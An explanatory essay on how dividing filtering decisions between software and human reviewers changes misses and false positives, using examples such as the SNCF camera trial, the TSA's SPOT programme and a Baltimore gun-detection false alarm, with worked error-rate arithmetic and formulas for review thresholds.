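# Full and partial automation of filtering decisions: how the split between computer and human changes the error rates

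## What is being divided between the computer and the person

Filtering means sorting a large stream of cases into those that need action and those that do not. Social media companies filter posts, hospitals filter scans, insurers filter claims and customs officers filter parcels. In automated filtering, a computer scores or sorts the cases, then either acts on the result by itself or passes some or all of the cases to a person, the reviewer, who decides. Either way, the process can act against a harmless case or let a harmful one through, and the division of work between computer and reviewer affects how often each error happens.

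The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 security cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, but only a few dozen people to watch them, so most of the live footage goes unwatched. In 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, France passed a law that allowed SNCF and a few other operators to try software on their live video. The decree that followed listed eight kinds of event for the software to detect, including abandoned objects, people in forbidden zones and dangerously dense crowds. According to the trial's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the software sent an alert when it detected one of these events, and a video operator looked at the picture and decided what to do. The law limited the software to sending alerts and prohibited any decision about an individual based on its output alone.

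France could instead have let the software stop the trains by itself whenever it detected someone on the track, or SNCF could have hired more people and bought no software.

### Who filters and who decides

A convenient vocabulary for these options comes from Kevin Macnish's *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), a paper on the ethics of automating closed-circuit television (CCTV). Macnish separates the filtering of information from the decision that follows it, which gives three modes:

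- manual: the operator filters and the operator decides;
- partial automation: the computer filters and the operator decides;
- full automation: the computer filters and the computer decides.

The manual mode also involves filtering, though it is easily overlooked. In 2007 Glasgow had eight operators for 420 CCTV monitors, roughly fifty each. An operator with fifty screens has to filter them by choosing which to watch, perhaps based on experience, habit or a prejudice about teenagers.

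A speed camera that measures a car's speed, reads its number plate and issues the ticket is fully automated. It is still fully automated if a clerk checks a sample of the tickets a month later, because for Macnish partial automation requires a person to act while the process is running. Macnish also allows for people to sort first and the computer second, when the equipment is too expensive to run on everything, but treats this as less common than the computer sorting first.

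In many working systems, the computer decides the clear cases alone and sends the doubtful ones to a person. These systems also count as partial automation, because a person still decides some cases before the system acts on them.

In partial automation, what the reviewer can see determines whether they have any chance of finding what the computer missed. Macnish describes a "Blinkered" operator, who sees only the screens where the computer has detected something suspicious, and an "Unblinkered" one, who gets the same alerts but can still look at every other screen. Plainer names for the two are flag-only review and open review. A guard who responds to alarms from a machine that tests passing luggage for traces of explosive is doing flag-only review, because the guard cannot detect traces in the other suitcases unaided. SNCF's operators received alerts during their ordinary video patrol,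 which is closer to open review.

Macnish argues that partial automation is usually the best of the three modes, but the terms are useful whether or not that is right.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless case that the process treats as a target. A false negative, or miss, is a target that the process lets through. In Macnish's example of a shop-door alarm, a customer who has paid but sets off the alarm is a false positive, and a thief who leaves without setting it off is a false negative.

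The seriousness of a number of errors depends on what it is divided by. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cameras in a large station pick up 10,000 bags in a week, and people have abandoned 100 of them.

| | Abandoned | Not abandoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that the filter should catch, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the filter does catch, here 80 out of 100, or 80%, which leaves a miss rate of 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

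That last number tends to surprise people. This filter is right about 95% of the ordinary bags and 80% of the abandoned ones, and yet six of its alerts in every seven are wrong. The reason is that ordinary bags outnumber abandoned ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the first group swamps a large share of the second. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

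If only 10 of the 10,000 bags were abandoned, the same filter would flag 8 of them along with about 500 others, and its precision would drop below 2%. If 1,000 were abandoned, it would flag 800 of them and 450 others, and its precision would rise to 64%. Precision can change this much while the software stays the same, so a figure from one station or one week can be badly misleading about another.

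People also confuse the share of alerts that are wrong with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless objects that trigger an alert. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, and 168 of them were wrong, mostly because the software had mistaken station furniture, puddles or reflections for luggage. The Comité d'évaluation reports this as 62% false positives, which is a share of the alerts and means that precision was 38%. The false positive rate could easily be tiny, but calculating it requires knowing how many harmless objects the software correctly ignored. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many abandoned objects it missed. To get either number, people have to watch the same footage and compare what they see with the software's alerts, which the operators in the trial rarely did.

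### An error exists only relative to a target

All of these numbers depend on agreement about what the filter is looking for, and people often disagree. Macnish imagines an airport security system whose purpose is to find "terrorists". This could mean only a terrorist who is about to destroy an aircraft, or it could mean any terrorist passing through, perhaps to visit a relative. The choice of definition changes whether the same decision about the same traveller counts as an error. If the target is the attacker, letting the visitor through is correct and stopping the visitor is a false positive, even if the police welcome it. If the target is any terrorist, stopping the visitor is correct and letting the visitor through is a miss.

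The French railway figures have the same problem. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects, 102 were correct in that there really was an unattended object. But 81 of those 102 objects were cleaning equipment, such as buckets and brooms, which SNCF did not count as relevant. Its rule covered only objects whose contents can't be seen, like a suitcase or an opaque rubbish bag, and objects that are dangerous in themselves, like a gas cylinder. By that standard only 21 alerts were useful, and precision falls from 38% to 8%.

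The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes between technical and operational false positives. In a technical false positive, the software misreads the picture. In an operational one, it correctly detects what its settings describe, but the operator has no use for the alert, as when a maintenance worker walks through a closed zone. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, logged 1,546 alerts for intrusion into forbidden zones during the Olympics. The software was technically right in 1,222 of them, or 79%, but RATP judged that only 11, less than 1%, had mattered operationally.

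Both percentages are accurate, so a salesman and a critic could honestly quote different figures. Each operator in the trial also decided for itself which alerts counted as relevant, so even the operational figures are hard to compare between operators.

### Errors that a later stage can still correct

Most filtering happens in stages. Macnish gives the example of an airport with five stages. Camera operators look for suspicious people, then watch those people for longer. Agents on the ground take over the watching, then remove some of the people for an interview, and finally police arrest or release them. The first stage might wrongly pick out 1,000 people and the second might still include 500 of them, with fewer at each later stage. Most of these people never learn that anyone was interested in them. An intermediate error is one that a later stage can still correct, while a final error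 remains when the process is over.

Real numbers are available for SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), a programme that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran at airports. *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the procedure. SPOT had no computer filter, so in Macnish's terms it was manual, but the arithmetic of stages is the same. Officers working in pairs scanned the checkpoint queue, with about thirty seconds per passenger, and added up points in their heads for signs of stress, fear or deception. If both officers agreed that a passenger had passed a threshold, a score at which the treatment of the case changes, they sent the passenger to a second screening, where staff asked questions and searched the passenger and their belongings. A passenger who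 passed another threshold there was referred to a police officer, who investigated and decided whether to make an arrest.

Between May 2004 and August 2008, passengers boarded aircraft at SPOT airports about 2 billion times. Officers sent 151,943 passengers to the second screening, roughly one for every 13,000 boardings. They referred 14,104 of those to the police, who arrested 1,083. The 2 billion figure counts frequent flyers many times and includes passengers who went through checkpoints that SPOT officers did not regularly staff, although Macnish describes it as the number of people the TSA observed.

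Of the people whom officers sent to the second screening, 137,839 went no further (Macnish's footnote has 138,922, apparently a subtraction error). These were intermediate false positives, which the next stage corrected. Another 13,021 were referred to the police but not arrested. Macnish treats the police interview as the last stage of SPOT, and so counts these as final false positives. About one in thirteen referrals to the police led to an arrest.

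That assumes the target was anyone the police had grounds to arrest. The most common reasons for arrest were being in the country illegally (427), outstanding warrants (209) and fraudulent documents (166). TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of the arrests. If SPOT's target was terrorists, all 14,104 referrals were false positives, as far as anyone knows.

The number of misses also depends on what SPOT was meant to detect. GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had moved through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. At least some of them were flying abroad to train or to join a group, with no apparent plan to attack the plane, and Macnish points out that such travellers may not behave suspiciously at all. Newspapers and politicians took GAO's finding as proof that the programme had failed, but these travellers are misses only if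 SPOT was meant to catch any terrorist. If it was meant to catch attackers, they are correct negatives. The TSA's stated purpose was vague enough to allow either reading.

None of this makes SPOT a good filter. In a later report (2013), GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Adding stages does not help much if the first one selects people almost at random.

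Which stage is final also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An arrest ends the airport's part, but a prosecutor and a court may still correct a mistake. In Macnish's example of a remote-controlled gun that fires at the suspect when an operator approves, nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

Misses are harder to correct than false alarms. Once a stage has let someone through, that system usually doesn't check them again, so an early miss tends to be final unless somebody else gets another look, either a reviewer who can search beyond the flags or a separate system further along. The TSA, for example, counted twenty layers of aviation security, and behaviour screening was one of them.

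### When a false alarm is cheap

This asymmetry is the main reason to accept intermediate false positives, or even to create more of them on purpose. Macnish illustrates it with a deliberately absurd example in which healthy terrorists on their way to destroy a plane almost always walk at 60 metres a minute, and most other people walk faster. Software could flag everyone who walks at that speed, and an operator could then rule out the innocent. But some terrorists limp and walk more slowly. To catch them, the software would have to flag everyone walking at 60 metres a minute or slower. This would also flag many harmless slow walkers, which may well be worth it if the only consequence for them is that an operator looks at a screen for a moment.

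Suppose that SNCF made the filter at the imaginary station more sensitive, so that it flagged 95 of the 100 abandoned bags instead of 80, and 15% of the ordinary ones instead of 5%. It would catch 15 more abandoned bags and raise 990 more false alerts. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to dismiss each picture, that adds five and a half hours of work a week, or 22 minutes for every additional abandoned bag caught. The extra work is easily worthwhile for finding a possible bomb, but probably not for finding lost umbrellas. If every alert cleared the platform before anyone had looked at the picture, the 990 extra false alerts would shut the station down.

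The calculation assumes that the reviewer has the five and a half hours and can dismiss the false alerts without also dismissing the fifteen real ones. Macnish compares false positives to the hay around the needle, because the more there are, the harder the real cases are to find. Even when an operator only glances at the screen, the person on it loses a little privacy without knowing it. The harm to that person increases sharply once somebody stops them. Macnish places this increase at the interview, but SPOT's second screening already involved questions and a search, so the 137,839 people who went no further had already suffered some harm.

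Macnish also suggests that false alarms might keep reviewers alert. An operator who knows that 60% of the flagged cases are harmless may be less inclined to approve them all without checking them. Macnish offers no measurements to support this conjecture.

An intermediate error, such as a false positive that reviewers cancel, can still have consequences if the alert also reaches someone else who acts on it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline of one such case. The district runs gun-detection software on more than 7,000 school cameras, and trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert before anyone notifies the police. On October 20, 2025, at 7:04 in the evening, the software issued an alert at Kenwood High School. Within two minutes the safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it. But the system also sends alerts and cancellations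 to other administrators, for their information, and at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, reported for CNN that armed police handcuffed and searched a student who had been holding an empty bag of chips.

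## Choosing where the person stands: what each arrangement does to the two errors

Baltimore County placed its safety staff after the filter, where they could cancel false alarms but would have had nothing to look at if the software had missed a real gun. Whoever designs such a system has several other positions to choose from:

- **Filter alone:** the computer flags cases and acts on its own flags.
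- **Person alone:** a person reads every case and decides.
- **Confirming (flag-only review):** the system acts on a flag only if a person agrees.
- **Open review:** the same, except that the person may also search the unflagged cases.
- **Either flag suffices:** the system acts if the filter or the person flags the case.
- **Panel:** the filter and a person judge each case separately, and somebody else settles their disagreements.
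- **Appeals:** the computer acts on its flags, and a person reads only the cases in which someone objects.
- **Referral by score:** the computer decides the cases with very high or very low scores, and a person decides those in the referral band between the two thresholds.

Some of these arrangements are much older than modern AI. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where automatic alerts support a human operator.

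### One stream, four arrangements

Suppose a stream contains 100,000 cases, such as posts, insurance claims or parcels, and 1,000 of them are bad. The filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A person who reads every case has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and so misses more bad cases but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

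The filter alone misses 100 of the 1,000 bad cases (10%) and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones (5%). The person alone misses 200 bad cases and wrongly flags 1,980 harmless ones.

The combined error rates of the filter and the person depend on how often the two make the same mistakes. The simplest assumption, though often false, is that their errors are independent. The person is then just as likely to recognise a bad case that the filter missed as one that it caught, and just as likely to clear a harmless case whether or not the filter flagged it.

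If the person confirms flags, the filter flags 900 of the bad cases and the person recognises 80% of them, or 720. That leaves 280 misses, including 100 that the filter never flagged and 180 that the person dismissed. The filter also flags 4,950 harmless cases, and the person wrongly confirms 2% of those, or 99.

If a flag from either the computer or the person is enough, a bad case gets through only when both miss it. They both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of the bad cases, which is 20 misses. A harmless case passes only when both clear it, which happens 95% × 98% = 93.1% of the time. The other 6.9% of harmless cases are false positives, 6,831 in all.

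| Arrangement | Misses | False positives | Cases the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Person alone | 200 | 1,980 | 100,000 |
| Person confirms flags | 280 | 99 | 5,850 |
| Either flag suffices | 20 | 6,831 | 94,150 |

In general, with independent errors, confirming gives:

sensitivity = filter's sensitivity × person's sensitivity

false positive rate = filter's false positive rate × person's false positive rate

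And the either-flag rule gives:

sensitivity = 1 − (filter's miss rate × person's miss rate)

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − filter's false positive rate) × (1 − person's false positive rate)

The formulas come from medicine, where doctors face the same problem when they combine two tests for one disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives them and lists some of the other names for the rules, such as "believe-the-negative" for confirming and "believe-the-positive" for the either-flag rule. It also shows that the error rates are the same whether everyone takes both tests or the second test is skipped when the first has already decided the result. In the either-flag arrangement, the person can therefore skip the 5,850 cases that the filter has flagged and read only the other 94,150.

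Confirming cuts false positives and adds misses, while the either-flag rule does the reverse. This holds for any error rates, whether or not the filter's and the person's errors are independent. Confirming catches only the bad cases that both the filter and the person catch, so it can never catch more than either would alone. The either-flag rule includes all the false positives of both, so it can never produce fewer than either would alone.

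Which rule is better depends partly on the base rate. In the example, confirming makes 379 errors and the either-flag rule makes 6,851. If half of the 100,000 cases were bad, confirming would make 14,050 errors and the either-flag rule would make 4,450, which is fewer than the person or the filter would make alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) similarly observes that requiring a clinician and an AI system to agree may work better when a disease is rare, while accepting a diagnosis from either may work better when it is common.

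But a total counts a miss and a false positive as equally bad, and they seldom are. When 1,000 of 100,000 cases are bad, confirming does the least harm of the four arrangements if a miss is less than about 23.5 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss is more than about 27 times as bad, the either-flag rule does the least harm. Between those values the person alone does best, provided there is money for 100,000 readings. The filter alone never does the least harm, whatever the ratio, but it needs no reviewers.

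The cost of reviewers matters more than the table suggests. At 20 seconds a case, confirming takes about 33 hours of work and reading everything takes 556. Suppose the organisation can pay for only 33 hours. Without a filter, a person could read 5,850 cases chosen at random and would catch 47 of the 58 or so bad ones among them, leaving 953 misses and 116 false positives overall. If the filter chooses the cases, the same person leaves 280 misses and 99 false positives in the same hours.

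Macnish writes in *Unblinking Eyes* that partial automation may reduce misses even when the operator sees only the flagged screens, because the computer may catch what the operator alone would have missed. This is quite likely right compared with a real operator watching fifty monitors, but wrong compared with an operator who examines everything, unless the filter also makes the operator more perceptive.

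### Loosening the filter

Of the 280 misses under confirming, 100 never reach the person, so more care or training can't recover them. The obvious remedy is to make the filter flag more items. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on testing for neglected tropical diseases, describes this approach as common practice in public health, most notably for HIV. A highly sensitive test comes first, and a highly specific one then checks the positives. The second test can be slow or expensive, as a human reviewer is, because only some people need it.

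Suppose that lowering the filter's threshold raises its sensitivity to 99% and its false positive rate to 20%. It now flags 990 of the bad cases and 19,800 of the harmless ones, 20,790 in all. The person, whose sensitivity is still 80% and false positive rate still 2%, confirms 792 of the bad cases and 396 of the harmless ones. Together, the filter and the person produce 208 misses and 396 false positives.

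Compared with the original filter, this arrangement catches 72 more bad cases, but it also produces 297 more false positives and requires 14,940 more readings, or about 207 for each extra catch. It must still miss slightly more bad cases than the person alone, who misses 200, because the filter loses 1% of them before the person dismisses a fifth of the rest.

But the person now reads 20,790 cases instead of 100,000, and may pay more attention to each. If this raises the person's sensitivity from 80% to 95%, the pair catches 99% × 95% = 94% of the bad cases. It then has about 60 misses and 396 false positives, fewer of both than the person alone (200 and 1,980) or the original filter alone (100 and 4,950).

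The pair misses about 60 cases, while the loosened filter would miss only 10 if it acted alone. But the loosened filter would also act against 19,800 harmless cases, compared with the pair's 396. Somewhere between its two settings, the filter alone would miss about 60 as well, but it would still have between 4,950 and 19,800 false positives.

These results depend on the assumption that reviewers pay closer attention when a filter shortens their queue. The reviewer's sensitivity must rise only from 80% to about 81% to match the 200 misses of the person alone, but it must reach about 91% to match the original filter's 100 misses, which is a large improvement to expect from a shorter queue. Whether reviewers improve at all needs to be tested, and they might instead get used to approving whatever the computer sends.

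A reviewer can also reach 95% sensitivity simply by confirming more flags, including more false ones. If the reviewer's false positive rate rose from 2% to 10% along with the sensitivity, the computer and reviewer together would produce 1,980 false positives, as many as the person alone.

A more attentive reviewer is no substitute for the looser filter, either. With the original filter, a reviewer with 95% sensitivity would still leave 145 misses, because 100 of them never reach the reviewer.

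### Searching beyond the flags

Open review gives the person some chance of finding those cases, depending on how they search. The original filter leaves 100 bad cases among the 94,150 it doesn't flag. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of these, or 9,415 cases, will see about 10 bad ones and catch 8, while wrongly flagging 188 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore reads nearly 1,200 cases per catch, compared with about eight among the flagged cases. Random search is a poor use of a reviewer, but a tip-off or a good hunch about where the filter is weak could reduce that number considerably.

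At the other extreme, a reviewer who reads all the unflagged cases and makes the final decision on the flagged ones makes as many errors as a person working without the filter, with 200 misses and 1,980 false positives. The filter changes these counts only if its flags affect how carefully the reviewer looks.

Open review looks better in a simulation of SNAP, the US federal food-assistance programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares two ways of finding payment errors. In one, reviewers check only the cases that the AI has flagged. In the other, they also carry out ordinary reviews among the unflagged cases. When the simulated AI flagged every error that it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with flag-only review and 27 with the combination. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, with the ordinary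 reviews catching some of the errors that the weaker AI had missed.

One weakness of the combination was that flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so if the reviewer failed to correct the error, nobody looked again. With less successful reviewers, the combination reached the target in 24 jurisdictions, one fewer than with the weaker AI. These results come from a model with assumed success rates, but the mechanism is plausible. When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the error may be less likely to be corrected than if the filter had never flagged the case.

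### When both make the same mistakes

The figure of 99 false positives for confirming assumes that the person's errors are independent of the filter's. The person wrongly flags 2% of all harmless cases, so the calculation assumed that the person would also wrongly confirm 2% of the filter's false flags. But the harmless cases that the filter flags tend to be the ones that look bad, so the person may wrongly confirm more than 2% of them. For example, a puddle that the software mistakes for a suitcase may look like a suitcase to the person too.

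Suppose the person confirms 30% of the original filter's false flags. Then 1,485 of the 4,950 false positives remain, fifteen times as many as before. The person could still have the same 2% false positive rate overall if they wrongly flagged 1,980 harmless cases in the whole stream, 1,485 among the filter's flags and 495 among the other 94,050 harmless cases. Anyone who had tested the person and the filter separately would have predicted 99 remaining false positives.

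Confirming still produces fewer false positives than the person working alone, but the reduction is now 25% instead of 95%. It is far less clear that this reduction is worth 80 more misses.

Face recognition shows how this can happen. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* points out that when a good algorithm wrongly matches two people, they probably look alike, so a human reviewer will also struggle to tell them apart. When the algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, the cause may be something a human can easily see past, such as a mask, make-up or a bad photograph. If that is right, a person who only confirms matches is left with the mistakes that are hard for humans to catch, because the easier ones are never sent for review.

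White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on this kind of task. Participants searched for a target among candidate faces that an algorithm had picked from a large database of passport photographs. They made errors more than 50% of the time with adult faces and more than 60% with children's, notably worse than in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. The experiment did not measure how strongly people's errors correlated with the algorithm's, but it suggests that a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases may not hold for cases that a computer has selected.

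Misses can also be correlated, which harms the either-flag rule most. Suppose the person still catches 800 of the 1,000 bad cases, but these include 765 of the 900 that the filter caught and only 35 of the 100 that it missed. The either-flag rule now leaves 65 misses instead of 20. Confirming leaves 235 instead of 280, because the person agrees more often with the filter's correct flags. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical tests that tend to agree: the second test becomes more sensitive among people who were positive on the first and less sensitive among those who were negative.

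So with positive correlation, confirming removes fewer false positives and the either-flag rule adds fewer catches. The side effects are also milder, because confirming loses fewer catches and the either-flag rule adds fewer false positives.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through the records of 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 who did not have cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The correlation between the two results was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example above, the errors of the filter and the person who confirms 30% of its false flags have a similar correlation, 0.46.

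The misses followed the same pattern. Each test missed one of the ten cancers, and it was the same cancer. If the misses had been independent, accepting either positive result would have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%, but it stayed at 90%. Ten cancers are too few to prove much about misses, but the figure for false positives comes from a far larger group.

A person and a computer should differ more than two runs of the same test, which are close to the worst case. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images presented as legal evidence, and recorded who was right about each of 999 images. The correlation between people and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another. A person was therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model would have been, though not a fully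 independent one.

A correlation of 0.3 matters a great deal when the errors are rare, even though it sounds weak. The table below applies it to the original filter and person, separately for the bad cases and the harmless ones. The last column gives the lowest and highest values possible when only the separate error rates of the filter and the person are known. Böttcher and colleagues give the inequalities that set these limits.

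| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming: misses | 280 | 244 | 200 to 300 |
| Confirming: false positives | 99 | 1,005 | 0 to 1,980 |
| Either flag suffices: misses | 20 | 56 | 0 to 100 |
| Either flag suffices: false positives | 6,831 | 5,925 | 4,950 to 6,930 |

With a correlation of 0.3, confirming leaves ten times as many false positives as the independent calculation predicts. The possible range is so wide that separate tests of the filter and the person are a poor guide to how many false positives the pair will leave. The only way to find out is to test them together on the same cases and count how often both are wrong.

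### Letting someone else settle the disagreements

Confirming and the either-flag rule are both crude, because each gives the same answer to every disagreement, whatever the case looks like. In the example with independent errors, the filter and the person disagree about 6,992 cases, of which 260 are bad and 6,732 are harmless. Confirming treats all of them as harmless, and the either-flag rule treats all of them as bad.

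Campagner and colleagues consider a system that accepts any verdict on which the person and the computer agree. They prove that the pair is more accurate than either partner alone if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements that the system settles in the person's favor, and the computer is right in more than half of those it settles in the computer's favor.

Their measure is the total number of correct decisions, which can hide a high error rate on bad cases when those cases are rare. In the example, confirming passes their test easily because treating all 6,992 disputed cases as harmless is right 6,732 times, but it is wrong about all 260 bad cases among them.

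A more careful method is to have someone look at the disputed cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simple version in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, where a person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without further discussion.

Suppose this arrangement uses the original filter and two people with the same abilities and independent errors. The filter and the first person both flag 720 of the bad cases. They disagree about another 260, and the second person flags 80% of those, or 208, so the arrangement catches 928 bad cases and misses 72. The filter and the first person both wrongly flag 99 of the harmless cases. They disagree about another 6,732, and the second person wrongly flags 2% of those, or about 135, which brings the total to about 234 false positives.

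With 72 misses and 234 false positives, this arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds than the filter alone or either person alone, even if neither person becomes more attentive. But the first person has to read all 100,000 cases, and the second has to read 6,992. Three people deciding by majority vote would leave 104 misses and 117 false positives, and would need about 204,000 readings because two of them would have to read every case.

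Berger and colleagues tried the method on six existing sets of human and machine judgements, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the method in every set.

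Part of the reason is again correlation, this time between the two people. In five of the six sets, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, even after allowing for how often they were right. If the second person always agreed with the first, they would settle every dispute in the first person's favour, and the results would be the same as for the first person working alone, with 200 misses and 1,980 false positives. A tie-breaker with different training, or different information about the case, would probably help more than a close colleague of the first person. Also, if the machine is much more accurate than the people, a human tie-breaker will often overrule it when it is right.

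A panel can also review cases that all the readers flagged. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a Stockholm trial in which two radiologists discussed every examination that any reader, human or AI, had called abnormal. This combines the either-flag rule with confirming. In the example, 7,811 cases would go to such a panel, including all but 20 of the 1,000 bad ones. The result would then depend on how many of those 980 the panel recognised.

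### Reviewing only the appeals

The arrangement that takes the least human work is to let the computer act alone and have a person review only the flagged cases whose owners complain.

Suppose one in five people flagged by the original filter appeals, whether or not the flag was right. The reviewer receives 1,170 appeals, of which 990 are from harmless cases. At a false positive rate of 2%, the reviewer reverses 970 of those decisions, leaving 3,980 false positives. The other 180 appeals are from bad cases, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% wrongly clears 36 of them, which raises the number of misses from 100 to 136.

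If everyone who was flagged appealed, the result would be the same as when a person confirms every flag, with 280 misses and 99 false positives. In practice, most people don't appeal, so a person never reviews most of the flags. Someone who doesn't know that a computer made the decision, can't follow the form or has no time will not appeal, even if the flag was wrong. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor guide to the number of false positives.

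A reviewer who confirms flags can stop a false positive before it does harm, whereas an appeal begins after the computer has removed the post or stopped the payment. In Macnish's terms, a filter whose penalties take effect before anyone hears the appeal is fully automated, like the speed camera.

People do not appeal when a filter wrongly lets them through, so an organisation that relies on objections to find these misses has to hear from someone else, such as a user who reports a threatening post or a customer who notices a fraudulent charge. These reports work like the second flag in the either-flag rule. They can recover some of the 100 missed cases, but only those with a victim who notices.

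## Setting the thresholds: which cases the computer decides and which go to a person

Most of the arrangements compared so far treat all flagged cases alike. But many filters give each case a score, and a case scored 99% is usually much more likely to be bad than one scored 60%. Referral by score therefore sends a person only the cases between two thresholds, while the computer passes those below and blocks those above. The right thresholds depend on how much harm a miss or a false positive does, how much a review costs, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

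### Three expected costs

Take a case that has probability p of being bad. Passing it does harm only if it is bad, and blocking it does harm only if it is harmless. Sending it to a reviewer takes the reviewer's time, and the reviewer may still make either mistake. The expected costs are:

pass = p × cost of a miss

block = (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

review = cost of a review + p × reviewer's miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × reviewer's false positive rate × cost of a false positive

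The best choice for each case is the one with the lowest expected loss. As an invented example, suppose a miss counts as a loss of 50, a false positive as 10 and a review as 1, and the reviewer misses 10% of bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If p is the probability that a case is bad, the expected loss is 50p for passing it, 10(1 − p) for blocking it, and 1 + 5p + 0.2(1 − p), or 1.2 + 4.8p, for sending it to review.

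Let p be the probability that an item should be blocked. Sending the item to a reviewer gives a lower expected loss than either passing or blocking it automatically when p is between about 2.7% (1.2 ÷ 45.2) and 59% (8.8 ÷ 14.8), so items in this range go to a person. If the reviewer misses 30% of the items that should be blocked and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the expected loss from review is 2 + 14p, and the range narrows to between 5.6% and 33%.

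| Chance that the case is bad | Pass | Block | Review, better reviewer | Review, worse reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 9.90 | 1.25 | 2.14 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 9.50 | 1.44 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.16 | 4.80 |
| 40% | 20.00 | 6.00 | 3.12 | 7.60 |
| 80% | 40.00 | 2.00 | 5.04 | 13.20 |

The lower threshold is 2.7%, far below 50%, because a miss costs fifty times as much as a review. Reviewing cases at this threshold is just worthwhile, even though a reviewer reads about 38 of them for each bad one.

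Above the upper threshold, the computer blocks a case without review because a reviewer might wrongly release it. When a case is 80% likely to be bad, the better reviewer has an 8% chance of wrongly releasing it, which adds 4 to the expected loss. Blocking it at once adds only 2. The French law on railway cameras prohibited decisions about individuals based on the software's output alone, which in effect set the upper threshold at 100%. A legislator could defend this by saying that a wrong decision by a machine is worse than the loss of 10 assigned to a false positive suggests. If that loss is raised to 100, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

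In general:

lower threshold = (cost of a review + reviewer's false positive rate × cost of a false positive) ÷ ((1 − reviewer's miss rate) × cost of a miss + reviewer's false positive rate × cost of a false positive)

upper threshold = ((1 − reviewer's false positive rate) × cost of a false positive − cost of a review) ÷ (reviewer's miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − reviewer's false positive rate) × cost of a false positive)

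When misses are more serious, both thresholds fall. If a miss is weighted 500 instead of 50, the band of scores sent to a reviewer runs from about 0.3% to 15%. The reviewer should see more of the low-scoring cases, but the computer should also block many more cases by itself, because a reviewer releases a tenth of the bad ones and each of those misses now does more harm.

The formulas don't include the filter's accuracy. If the costs and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, a better filter doesn't change the thresholds, but fewer cases fall between them.

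### When no case is worth a review

Without a reviewer, the computer should switch from passing to blocking at the point where both have the same expected loss. In the example, this is p = 1/6, or about 17%, where the expected loss is 8.33 either way. A reviewer can reduce the loss most at this point, so if review isn't worthwhile here, it isn't worthwhile at any other value of p.

At p = 1/6, review costs 1 + 8.33 × (reviewer's miss rate + reviewer's false positive rate). This reaches 8.33 when the two error rates sum to 0.88. Beyond that the band vanishes, and full automation with a single threshold at 17% is cheapest. In general, review pays for some cases only if:

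reviewer's miss rate + reviewer's false positive rate < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss) − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a false positive)

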